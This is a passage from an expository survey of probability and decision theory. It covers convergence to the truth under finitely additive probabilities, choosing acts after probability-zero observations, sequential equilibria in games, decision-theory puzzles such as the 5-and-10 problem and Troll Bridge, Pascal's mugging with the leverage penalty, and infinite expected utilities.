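*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) uses infinitesimals to give Belot some of the modesty he wanted. In its model, the number of coin tosses is an infinitely large whole number. The agent converges to the truth about a hypothesis, except on a set of infinitesimal probability, exactly when the infinitely late tosses add nothing noticeable about it. Otherwise, the probability of failure isn't infinitesimal. For example, if the hypothesis is that the last toss lands heads, an agent with a fair coin assigns it probability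 1/2 until that toss. The approach keeps the usual rules of probability, but its sequences have a last toss, unlike an ordinary endless sequence.

Cisewski and colleagues would rather judge an agent's modesty by whether shared evidence would bring it into agreement with others. They rely on a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two countably additive agents give probability zero to the same events, each is certain that the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event will shrink to zero as shared evidence accumulates.

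### Agents that doubt they will converge

Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) answers Belot by giving up countable additivity, since a merely finitely additive agent can doubt that it will converge. In his example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, a coin's chance of heads changes at some toss N, either from 9/10 to 1/10 or from 1/10 to 9/10, and the agent considers the two directions equally likely. De Finetti's lottery picks N, so the agent is always certain that the change is still to come.

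After nine heads and one tail, the odds are 9⁸ (about 43 million) to 1 that the chance of heads started at 9/10, so the agent concludes that the long-run frequency of heads will be 1/10. But if the frequency does tend to 1/10, the agent will eventually see mostly tails and become certain that the long-run frequency is 9/10. It goes wrong in the same way if the frequency tends to 9/10, and it can foresee all of this before the first toss.

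Cisewski and colleagues object that Elga's analysis relies on histories that run past the change, to which the agent gives probability zero at every stage. The agent is practically certain in advance that its opinion will be right at any particular late toss. Both descriptions are accurate, since the change is certain to come but not by any particular toss. But the convergence theorem is about the whole sequence, and on that reading Elga is right. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020), which shares four authors with the earlier criticism, describes his agent as having probability 1 of converging to a falsehood.

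In a cleaner example from Cisewski and colleagues, the coin is fair until the change, and its chance of heads then becomes either 1/10 or 9/10. Every finite history has the same probability in both cases. The agent knows in advance that its probability for each long-run frequency will stay at 1/2 for ever.

Nielsen and Stewart prove that such modesty can be very general. Any probabilities for finite sequences of tosses extend to a merely finitely additive assignment that gives every typical set probability 1. So each countably additive agent has a counterpart that makes the same predictions about any finite number of tosses, but expects to fail wherever failure is typical. But as Gong and colleagues point out, the counterpart is certain from the start that the frequency of heads will swing between 0 and 1, and no data can make it less certain.

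### Becoming certain of a falsehood

Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive for H if it leads the agent to certainty in the wrong answer about H. They consider this worse than endless swings, because an agent can't tell certainty of a falsehood from certainty of a truth. The blocks of heads and tails were a deceptive sequence for the agent that was sure of a limiting frequency. More generally, under either kind of additivity, if an agent gives probability 1 to a hypothesis, every sequence on which the hypothesis is false is deceptive.

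A countably additive agent gives deceptive sequences probability zero, but a modest agent may not. Another of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions mixes a countably additive assignment, here the one for a fair coin, with one that gives every event probability 0 or 1 and every typical set probability 1. Suppose each has weight 1/2. The second assignment gives one result of each toss probability 1, and these results make up a sequence s. But it gives s itself probability zero, because a single sequence is a meagre set.

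Let H be the hypothesis that the frequency of heads swings all the way between 0 and 1. The fair coin gives H probability 0 and the other assignment gives it probability 1, so the agent starts with probability 1/2 for H. Once a toss departs from s, the other assignment is ruled out, and the agent's probability for H drops to 0 and stays there. The agent is certain that such a toss will come, so it gives probability 1/2 to H being true and its ending up certain that H is false. As in Dubins's example, the probabilities that the first departure comes at each particular toss add up to only 1/2, even though the agent is certain of a departure.

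Gong and colleagues deny that this is modesty, because after the departure the agent will give away a ticket on H, exactly as it would if it had never doubted itself. They are right about choices made after the data come in. The doubt can still affect earlier choices, because the agent might pay to avoid seeing the data, but this is hardly what Belot meant by modesty about learning.

### Converging without countable additivity

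These examples might suggest that only countably additive agents can count on reaching the truth. In September 2026, *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* proved otherwise. Its simplest counterexample is an agent with three hypotheses about a sequence of tosses:

- With probability 1/2, there is exactly one head, on a toss picked by a version of de Finetti's lottery.
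- With probability 1/4, there is exactly one head, on toss k with probability 1/2^k.
- With probability 1/4, the coin is fair.

A countably additive companion replaces the first hypothesis with "there are no heads at all". As with Vovk's null event, this makes no difference to predictions about any finite number of tosses. The two agents differ only on questions without a deadline:

| Ticket pays 1 if | Finitely additive agent | Companion |
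|---|---|---|
| The first toss lands heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A head appears within 10 tosses | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| A head appears within a million tosses | Just under 0.5 | Just under 0.5 |
| A head ever appears | 1 | 0.5 |

After any finite data, the first agent's probability for an event equals the companion's probability for either the same event or one that differs only in whether it includes the sequence with no heads. For instance, the first agent's probability for "exactly one head" equals the companion's for "at most one head". Both start at 0.75 and rise to 0.9995 after ten tails. If toss 11 lands heads, both drop to 0.50. They then rise to 0.999 after ten more tails, or fall to 0 after a second head.

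The convergence theorem applies to the companion. The theorem's exceptions can't include any sequence with exactly one head, because the companion gives each of these a positive probability. The first agent's lottery involves only such sequences, so the exceptions have probability zero for the first agent too. The first agent also gives probability zero to the sequence with no heads, which is the only one on which the paired events can differ. So for every event, the first agent is certain that its probability will tend to the truth.

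An observer who sees only the agent's predictions and its bets with deadlines therefore can't tell whether it is countably additive. The observer could tell by offering an open-ended ticket, because the first agent would pay up to 1 for a ticket on a head ever appearing, but less than 0.50 for one with any deadline. Convergence doesn't prevent this agent from reasoning to foregone conclusions either. Whenever the first head comes, the probability of "exactly one head" will be 0.50, down from 0.75 at the start.

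The same agent shows how almost-sure convergence, the kind in the theorem, differs from almost-uniform convergence. An agent converges almost uniformly if, for any small probability, it can exclude a single set of sequences less probable than that and then, for each size of error, name a toss after which the error stays below that size on all the remaining sequences. Under countable additivity, the two kinds of convergence coincide. This agent, however, is certain that its error will vanish but can't name a toss after which the error will probably stay small. Whatever toss it names, it gives a probability of more than 1/2 to the first head coming later, and when that head comes, its probability for "exactly one head" will be wrong by 0.50.

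Countable additivity isn't necessary even for almost uniform convergence, the stronger kind. Suppose that an agent who sees the first head on toss k assigns a probability of only 1/(k+1) to more heads following. A late first head then causes only a small error. The paper proves that such agents converge almost uniformly, although their probabilities are only finitely additive.

In 2021, Michael Nielsen proposed that almost-uniform convergence requires only two steps of the earlier proof: approximating every event by one that finitely many tosses settle, and adding up the stages at which a probability could first cross a given level. The new paper shows that both steps are necessary but not sufficient together. They give a small set of exceptions for each size of error, but almost-uniform convergence needs one small set that works for all sizes. Without countable additivity, infinitely many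 small sets can combine into a large one. Nobody has yet found the missing condition, or a condition that identifies exactly which agents converge almost surely.

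## Choosing an act after a probability-zero observation

An agent usually has to act long before its beliefs converge, possibly after an observation to which it gave probability zero. It can follow a plan made beforehand, or wait for the observation and choose the best act by its new beliefs. After an observation of positive probability, both methods lead to the same act. A plan's expected utility is the sum, over all possible observations B, of P(B) times the expected utility of the planned act given B, so the best plan contains the best act for each B with positive probability. If P(B) is zero and utilities are finite, the act planned for B adds nothing to the sum, so plans that differ only in that act have the same expected utility.

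### Plans made in advance and choices made later

Suppose a coin could land on its left or right edge, each with probability zero. If it lands on an edge, the agent may pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is the right edge. Before the toss, planning to buy and planning to refuse both have an expected utility of 0. Dominiak and colleagues use this indifference to define null events. An event is null if changing what acts pay on it never changes the agent's preferences. So nobody can learn the agent's opinion about the edges from its ordinary choices before the toss.

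An agent that waits until the coin is on its edge can't treat the two options as equal. Buying has an expected value of about 0.17 if the agent now gives the right edge a probability of 2/3, and about −0.17 if it gives the right edge 1/3. Planning in advance requires only the agent's present probabilities and utilities, whereas choosing later requires a probability conditional on the null event.

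The agent can break some ties without one, for instance by refusing any bet that could lose money but couldn't make any. This rule doesn't help with the ticket, which could win or lose.

Planning in advance constrains the choice of act more when readings are continuous. With the faulty gauge from earlier, "X is positive" has a probability of 1/3 after any reading below 10, and such readings have a total probability of 3/4. A plan to pay 0.50 after all of them for a ticket on "X is positive" loses 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 on average. But a plan to pay 0.50 only if the reading is exactly 2 loses nothing on average. The best plans therefore involve refusing the ticket at almost every reading below 10, but for any particular reading, some best plan involves buying it.

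Siniscalchi (2021) proposes a way to rank plans in advance that takes null events into account. Consider every small change to the agent's beliefs that gives each possible piece of information a positive probability and stays close to the agent's conditional beliefs. One plan is better than another if it has a higher expected payoff under all of these changes. Suppose the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the right edge, given an edge landing. If we raise the probability of an edge landing from zero to a small ε, buying the ticket has an expected gain of about ε/6, so the plan to buy ranks higher. This makes planning agree with later choice, but only because the agent has already supplied the 2/3.

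### The entry game

Game theorists can't ignore null events, because what a player would do after a move that nobody expects can be the reason nobody makes it. Suppose an entrant can stay out of a market, which pays it 2, or come in by route L or route R. The incumbent sees that the entrant has come in, but not by which route, and then fights or yields. The payoffs after entry are:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent yields |
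|---|---|---|
| Entrant uses L | Entrant −1, incumbent 2 | Entrant 3, incumbent 1 |
| Entrant uses R | Entrant −1, incumbent 0 | Entrant 3, incumbent 1 |

Suppose that, after seeing entry, the incumbent assigns probability p to the entrant having used L. Fighting is worth 2p and yielding is worth 1, so the incumbent should fight if p is above 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In one equilibrium of this game, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out, since 2 is better than −1. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because the incumbent is certain it won't have to carry out the plan. In another equilibrium, the entrant uses R and the incumbent yields. When the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out, the ratio formula gives 0/0 for p.

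Nash equilibrium requires only that each player's plan be best when the game begins. It would therefore allow the incumbent to deter entry by planning to fight, even if fighting were always worse for it than yielding. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) excludes such empty threats by requiring strategies to be sequentially rational, meaning that every decision is part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Each player therefore needs beliefs about what has happened so far, even at points it doesn't expect to reach.

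Kreps and Wilson obtain these beliefs by supposing that players make small mistakes. If every move has some positive probability, every observation does too, and the ratio formula gives beliefs everywhere. A sequential equilibrium uses the limits of these beliefs as the mistakes shrink to zero. In the entry game, the result depends on which mistakes we suppose:

| Probabilities of mistaken entry | Limit of p | Value of fighting | Incumbent | Entrant's best reply |
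|---|---|---|---|---|
| L 2ε, R ε | 2/3 | 4/3 | Fights | Stay out |
| L ε, R 2ε | 1/3 | 2/3 | Yields | Come in |
| L ε², R ε | 0 | 0 | Yields | Come in |

Staying out is an equilibrium for the entrant if mistakes favour L by two to one. It is not an equilibrium if mistakes favour R, because the incumbent would then yield and the entrant would do better by coming in. In all three rows, the probability of staying out tends to 1, so the incumbent's prior is the same in the limit and we can't use it to choose between the rows.

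A conditional probability system can represent the incumbent's belief directly, with "stay out" in the first layer and the two routes in the second. Infinitesimals also remove the tie between the incumbent's plans. If L has probability 2e and R has probability e, planning to fight contributes 2e × 2 = 4e to the incumbent's expected payoff and planning to yield contributes 3e, so fighting is better both before and after entry.

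### What the small mistakes rule out

Any value of p from 0 to 1 is the limit of some pattern of mistakes, so Kreps and Wilson's condition doesn't restrict the incumbent's belief. In this game it allows the same beliefs as weak sequential equilibrium, which puts no restriction on beliefs at points that play doesn't reach. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) attributes weak sequential equilibrium to Roger Myerson.

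The condition matters more when several players could have made mistakes. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives an example in which four players should all choose R, and a fifth learns only that exactly two of them chose L. The fifth player might believe that those two were either players 1 and 2 or players 3 and 4, with probability 1/2 each. A conditional probability system allows this belief, but Kreps and Wilson's condition does not. If the players make mistakes independently, the probability of the pair {1, 2} times that of {3, 4} must equal the probability of {1, 3} times that of {2, 4}. Here the first product is 1/4 and the second is 0.

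Beliefs that explain an unexpected action as a mistake can still be strange. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), each player can try a risky option or take a safe one. In one sequential equilibrium, a player who sees the other return to the safe option becomes certain that the other's experiment succeeded. But returning to the safe option after a success is strictly dominated, meaning another choice is better whatever happens. The paper excludes this belief by considering mistakes only by players who have not yet succeeded.

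In the entry game, the entrant's payoffs can help the incumbent interpret unexpected entry. Suppose that L now gives the entrant −1 if the incumbent fights and only 1 if it yields. L is then always worse for the entrant than staying out, whereas R could give it 3. An incumbent that sees entry should probably conclude that the entrant used R, and yield. But mistakes that favour L still support the equilibrium with no entry, because Kreps and Wilson's condition doesn't depend on payoffs. With the original payoffs, this reasoning doesn't help the incumbent, since L and R are equally attractive to the entrant.

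De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, makes such reasoning precise using beliefs with infinitesimal probabilities. A cautious player gives every strategy of the other players a positive probability, so nothing they do is a null event. The player also treats each of their sensible strategies as infinitely more likely than all the non-sensible ones combined, in that the ratio of the second probability to the first is infinitesimal. The definition of "sensible" becomes stricter in stages. At the first stage, a strategy must be a best reply to some cautious belief. At the second, it must be a best reply to some cautious belief that the other players are sensible in the first sense, and so on. After a surprising move, the player credits the others with the highest level of sophistication that fits what they have done.

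De Vito proves that the strategies that survive all the stages are those left by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. With the changed payoffs, we first delete L. Fighting is then never better than yielding and is worse against R, so we delete it too. The entrant can now get 3 by using R, so we also delete staying out. With the original payoffs, we can't delete anything, so both fighting and yielding survive.

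De Vito's definition selects the same strategies as an earlier one that uses real-valued conditional probabilities. The infinitesimals in De Vito's version mainly allow a single set of beliefs to satisfy all the stages. With real-valued probabilities, a strategy that is infinitely less likely than another must have probability zero, so a belief that works at one stage can fail at another.

### Equilibria that don't rely on one belief

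Milchtaich argues that an equilibrium shouldn't rely on an arbitrary choice among equally reasonable beliefs. In an agnostic sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal under every belief that attributes a surprise to a minimal set of departures from the expected strategies. A set is minimal if the surprise could not have happened with only some of those departures. Milchtaich proves that strategies meet this requirement exactly when they form a sequential equilibrium under every belief that Kreps and Wilson's condition allows.

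In the entry game, the two minimal explanations are that the entrant used L, so p = 1, and that it used R, so p = 0. Fighting is optimal only if the entrant used L, so the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight is not agnostic. The equilibrium in which the entrant uses R and the incumbent yields is agnostic, because the incumbent expects entry and can update with the ratio formula.

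Minimal explanations also avoid a problem that Kreps and Ramey (1987) describe in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. In their example, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and none of them knows the order. Players 1 and 3 are both expected to quit, so player 2 doesn't expect a turn. If player 2 does get a turn, its equilibrium strategy is optimal only if player 2 gives each order a probability of at least 1/3. A single theory of how the others play can justify these probabilities only if both of them sometimes fail to quit. But player 2's strategy is based on the assumption that the next player will certainly quit. Minimal explanations never require further departures from expected play later in the game.

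Some games have no agnostic equilibrium. Suppose the entrant's payoff from staying out is 4 instead of 2. The entrant should then stay out whatever the incumbent plans, but neither fighting nor yielding is optimal for the incumbent under both explanations of entry. Milchtaich therefore also allows solutions that leave some choices open. In this game, the solution would have the entrant stay out and leave the incumbent's response to entry unspecified.

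Such solutions can still make precise predictions. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar bill is equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. A seller knows which and offers to sell this information to a buyer, who can open only one box. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is less strict than sequential equilibrium, the price can be anything from 0 to 0.50. If the price is 0.20, for example, the buyer would conclude from any other price that the bill is in the blue box, and would open that box without paying. In Milchtaich's solution, the seller gets exactly 0.50. If the seller asks for 0.30, paying gives the buyer 0.70 wherever the bill is, while every alternative gives 0.50 or less in at least one case. The solution therefore can't rule out that the buyer would pay 0.30, so it can't rely on the buyer's refusal to keep the price at 0.20.

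This is a good test of whether a prediction depends on an arbitrary belief. It is less useful as advice to an incumbent already facing an entrant, because it leaves open whether to fight.

### Games with a continuum of moves

If a player can choose any price in an interval, small mistakes can't give every price a positive probability. According to *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026), Myerson and Philip Reny solved this with generalised sequences of strategies that eventually give each action a positive probability. But the limits are only finitely additive distributions over outcomes, and there may be no actual strategies that produce them.

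Greinecker and colleagues obtain countably additive distributions by assuming that players observe earlier moves through noise, with signal densities that vary continuously with the moves. Mistakes then only need to give positive probability to every open set of actions, such as every small interval of prices. The noise assumption excludes games in which players see a continuous choice exactly.

Without such an assumption, there may be no equilibrium of any kind. In one of their examples, Ann chooses an amount a from 0 to 1 to pay, while Bob chooses b, which is 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product a × b and guesses b. She loses the amount she paid, and if her guess is wrong, she loses another 1 and Bob gains 1. Ann learns b if she pays any positive amount, so she always prefers a smaller positive amount, but she learns nothing about b if she pays zero.

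Milchtaich's approach also has trouble with continuous moves. He describes a game by Myerson and Reny in which player 1 either lets chance draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 or picks the number himself. Player 2 sees the number and wants to act according to how it was chosen. Suppose player 2 was certain that player 1 would leave it to chance, and then sees 0.3. A chance draw of exactly 0.3 has probability zero, so the minimal explanation is that player 1 picked it. The same holds for every other number, so player 2 would always suspect player 1. The density rule gives a more sensible answer. Chance has a density of 1 at 0.3 and the alternative has a prior of zero, so player 2 should remain certain that the number came from chance. Milchtaich suggests that the problem may come from the continuum, since players can communicate only finitely many digits in a finite time.

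### Acts that the agent is certain to reject

An agent's own options can also have probability zero. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by its expected utility conditional on the agent performing it. *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (Pruss, 2026) describes an agent that will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. The agent can leave the coin fair, for an expected payoff of $3, or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4, for an expected payoff of $2. A perfectly rational agent is certain to leave the coin fair, so it gives "I load the coin" probability zero. But then the probability of heads given loading is undefined, so the agent can't calculate the $2 expected payoff that was its reason for not loading the coin.

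Some philosophers deny that deliberating agents should have probabilities for their own acts. Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* discusses a weak version of this view, which forbids only probabilities of 0 and 1, and a strong version, which forbids any probability. The weak version would avoid Pruss's problem by forbidding the certainty that causes it. The strong version wouldn't help evidential decision theory, because the ratio formula needs a probability for loading.

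In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the strong version and one of Levi's arguments for it, which assumes that a rational agent is certain it will choose rationally. His reply is a good one for most agents. An agent's evidence about its own rationality is rarely conclusive, and even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may need time to work out which option is rational, so it can compare the two options while loading still has a positive probability.

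In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) isn't fully satisfied with appeals to agents' imperfection. Even an imperfect agent may be certain from the start that it will choose a doughnut over a year of torture. And Good's theorem, as philosophers usually interpret it, concerns what a perfectly rational agent would choose with more information. Pruss thinks we could probably extend the theorem to the limit of ever more perfect agents, but would prefer not to have to.

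### Making small errors on purpose

The missing value can lead to a bad choice. In a problem from *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its estimate of the payoff from taking the $10 is conditional on an event of probability zero and could be anything. If that estimate is $0, the agent takes the $5, as it expected, and never discovers that the estimate was wrong. If it gave taking the $10 any positive probability, its estimate would be correct. The post therefore uses limits of beliefs that give every act positive probability, much as Kreps and Wilson do, and proves that an agent with such limiting beliefs takes the $10.

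A later comment on the post describes a case in which the method fails. Two agents share a payoff. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. Suppose that, along the sequence of approximations, the second agent chooses 1 with probability 4ε, and that the first agent ends the game in three quarters of those cases. The expected payoff given that the second agent chooses 1 is then 1/4, so the second agent chooses 1/2. This expected payoff stays at 1/4 even as the probability that the first agent ends the game tends to zero. If the agents' mistakes were independent, choosing 1 would have an expected payoff of almost 1. The agents therefore need Kreps and Wilson's assumption that mistakes are independent, as well as their use of limits.

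An agent could instead make real errors at random, so that none of its acts has probability zero. This works for Pruss's coin, because a loaded coin has a 1/4 chance of heads whether the agent loaded it by choice or by accident. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that errors could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions. The post's larger objection is that doing something by accident can have different consequences from doing it by choice, for instance if another agent is trying to predict the choice.

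*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, gives an extreme case. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as a random error, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. An agent that expects crossing to go badly crosses only by mistake, so every crossing ends in an explosion and confirms its expectation. A simple learner that starts out optimistic avoids this trap, because it crosses by choice and finds that the bridge is safe.

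An agent that reasons about its own program can't rely on optimism. If it proved that crossing leads to a loss, it would cross only by error or because its logic was inconsistent, and in either case it would lose. The agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to a loss, and doesn't cross. Random errors would make the probability of a loss given crossing well defined, but that probability would describe accidental crossings, and the agent needs to know about deliberate ones.

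### Taking the conditional probability as basic

A full conditional probability doesn't require any errors. The agent can assign probability zero to loading the coin and still assign probability 1/4 to heads given loading, which makes loading worth $2. In the problem with the two bills, the agent values the $10 correctly if it gets $10 in every possibility in which it takes that bill.

The axioms don't require the value of 1/4. If the agent assigns probability x to heads given loading, then loading is worth 1 + 4x dollars, so with any x below 1/2 the agent keeps the coin fair and never tests its opinion. This is harmless here, and the agent can get the right value from what it knows about the coin. Pruss accepts that full conditional probabilities would supply the 1/4 but thinks they bring many complications. He also considers treating probabilities under a supposition as basic, separate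 from both conditional and unconditional ones.

In the comments, Pruss argues that neither approach solves the problem if a perfectly rational agent cannot act irrationally, because the agent then has to suppose something impossible. Hájek's distinction between being certain not to do something and being unable to do it weakens this objection, but Pruss has an example that is harder to answer. Suppose the agent also gets a $10 bonus if it is not perfectly rational by nature. If loading the coin would show that the agent isn't, loading is worth $12 and leaving the coin fair only $3. But then loading looks rational, so it wouldn't show that the agent is irrational, and without the bonus loading is worth only $2. Knowing the coin's bias no longer helps, because the agent needs to know what kind of agent would load the coin.

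## Very small probabilities joined to very large stakes

An event with a tiny positive probability, unlike a null event, can outweigh everything else in a plan's expected utility if the stakes are large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky described two problems that follow. In Pascal's mugging, absurd possibilities control an agent's choices. In Pascal's Muggle, the agent prevents this by giving such possibilities priors so low that no evidence could make it believe them.

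### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people. In a later version, the stranger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) of lives. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

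Suppose the agent wants to save as many lives as possible and, like the universal mixture, assigns a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ to a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe. If the stranger had offered only a googol lives, the agent could reply that the full story, with its other universe and its laws, takes more than 332 bits to describe. Its prior would then be less than about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the offer would be worth less than one life in expectation. To offset a googolplex lives in this way, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long, but a googolplex is easy to describe, so the story can be much shorter. If it takes 10,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and the expected number of lives saved is about 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 3,010).

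Smaller numbers don't cause this problem. Nick Bostrom retold the story with 10¹⁸ days of happiness, and Yudkowsky answered that he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. He also objects when people use the name for any high-stakes appeal, since high stakes don't imply a low probability.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that an agent may discount a tiny chance of a great reward if the alternative offers many symmetric chances that the agent hadn't noticed. Perhaps refusing to pay the stranger is as likely to save a googolplex of lives as paying is. But the symmetry would have to be almost perfect. If paying has a probability p of saving the lives and refusing has a probability of 0.999999p, the difference is a millionth of p, and multiplying it by a googolplex still gives an enormous number. An exact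 balance would also be a coincidence, because the stranger's promise is at least weak evidence of what he or she will do.

### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a prior that takes the agent's own position into account. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only a few people in every N can be in that person's position. An agent that doesn't yet know who it is should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being in that position. *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty.

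Suppose the agent then sees evidence that is K times as probable if the stranger is honest as it is otherwise. The odds rise from about 1/N to K/N. As long as K is much smaller than N, the posterior is also about K/N, so

expected lives saved ≈ N × K/N = K.

| Lives at stake (N) | Strength of evidence (K) | Posterior | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁹ |
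| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹¹ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 0.999 | 999,000 |

The stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. In the last row, the evidence is strong enough to overcome the penalty, so the agent believes the claim and expects to save nearly all the lives.

The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Even with no evidence, paying five dollars saves one expected life, which is a bargain. The agent also has to add up its chances of saving N lives, N + 1 lives, N + 2 lives and so on. Each chance adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. A hypothesis that takes k bits to describe then has a prior of about 2⁻ᵏ/N and adds only about 2⁻ᵏ expected lives, which makes the total finite.

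An agent with this prior can still learn that it has unusual influence. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that it depends on the 10¹¹ or so people who have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 226 coin tosses. If only people on Earth have experiences like ours, looking around a room provides enough evidence.

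### Pascal's Muggle

In Yudkowsky's second story, the stranger tears open the sky and appears in the gap, seated at a keyboard, but an agent that gave the offer a prior of one in a googolplex still doesn't believe it. Yudkowsky estimates that everything a person could observe in a century has a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, and the agent would need a ratio of about 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. A hallucination would become the better explanation long before the evidence was that strong.

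The agent would still pay, by the arithmetic above. If the gap in the sky has a K of a billion, five dollars will save a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this because the agent would pay while remaining almost certain that paying does no good. In his more troubling example, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. Her colleague rejects the equations because, if they were true, people alive today would have too much influence. The leverage penalty has led him to a mistake about physics that choosing sensibly between bets won't correct.

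The ratio formula connects the two problems. For any hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H given E).

Let H be the hypothesis that paying will save a googolplex of lives, and E the event that the sky opens. Suppose the agent gives E a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and would give H a probability of 1/2 after seeing E. Then P(H) is already at least 5 × 10⁻³¹. Multiplying this by a googolplex gives such a large expected number of lives saved that paying seems overwhelmingly worthwhile before the stranger has shown the agent anything. An agent that conditionalises and values every life equally therefore can't refuse at that point and still be open to persuasion by seeing the sky open.

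Yudkowsky responds by giving up coherence. He would refuse at first, but if the sky opened he would conclude that his prior had been a mistake rather than simply multiply it by the likelihood ratio. He defends this by arguing that nobody with limited computing power can work out everything their assumptions imply. This is sensible for a person, but like Ortoleva's threshold rule, it needs an account of which observations justify a new prior. Yudkowsky concedes that this part is underspecified and calls the whole problem "wide-open".

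Another response is to choose a policy for dealing with such strangers. An agent that pays anyone who names a large number will attract liars, so it should refuse when the stranger offers no evidence. It should pay once the stranger has opened the sky, because someone who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars than lying. This explains why most people would react differently in the two cases. But the harm that liars can do is limited to our own world, and a 10⁻³¹ chance of saving a googolplex of lives outweighs it. The policy therefore works only for an agent that already has a much lower prior or doesn't value every life equally.

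### Infinitely many hypotheses

An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can face the problem of infinite expected payoffs even if no mugger makes it an offer. Suppose that hypothesis Hₙ has a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and that some act pays 3ⁿ if Hₙ is true. The expected payoff of the act is 3/2 + 9/4 + 27/8 + …, which is infinite.

Even strong evidence may leave the expected payoff infinite. This happens if the evidence has a probability of at least some fixed c above zero under every hypothesis, because the posterior of Hₙ is then at least c × 2⁻ⁿ. For example, suppose the evidence has probability 1 under H₁ and 0.001 under all the others. The posterior of H₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.999, but the remaining 0.001 keeps the expected payoff infinite. The expected payoff becomes finite only if the probability of the evidence falls quickly enough from one hypothesis to the next. If it is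 2⁻ⁿ under Hₙ, the posterior becomes 3 × 4⁻ⁿ, and the expected payoff is 9.

Infinite expected payoffs make it hard to choose between acts. An act that pays 3ⁿ and one that pays 3ⁿ − 5 both have an infinite expected payoff, although the first is better under every hypothesis. If the payoffs alternate between gains and losses, the expected payoff may be undefined.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, for an agent with a Solomonoff-type prior, a computable utility function has finite expected values only if it is bounded. The proof uses the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for a certain input, which grows faster than any computable function. There are hypotheses whose utilities grow equally fast, while their probabilities shrink more slowly. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009)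 extends the result to an agent that chooses between policies and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses or use an uncomputable utility function.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and measures infinite expectations with hyperreal numbers. The St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, has an expected value of log₂(ω), where ω is a fixed infinite number. A chance p of playing the gamble is worth p × log₂(ω). The agent therefore prefers a 2 per cent chance of playing to a 1 per cent chance, but values both above any finite payoff. The method makes infinite expectations easier to compare, but tiny probabilities still dominate the agent's choices.

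### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding this domination has a drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 swaps the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

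A ranking of gambles must therefore have at least one of these features:

- It is reckless: for any sure payoff and any probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
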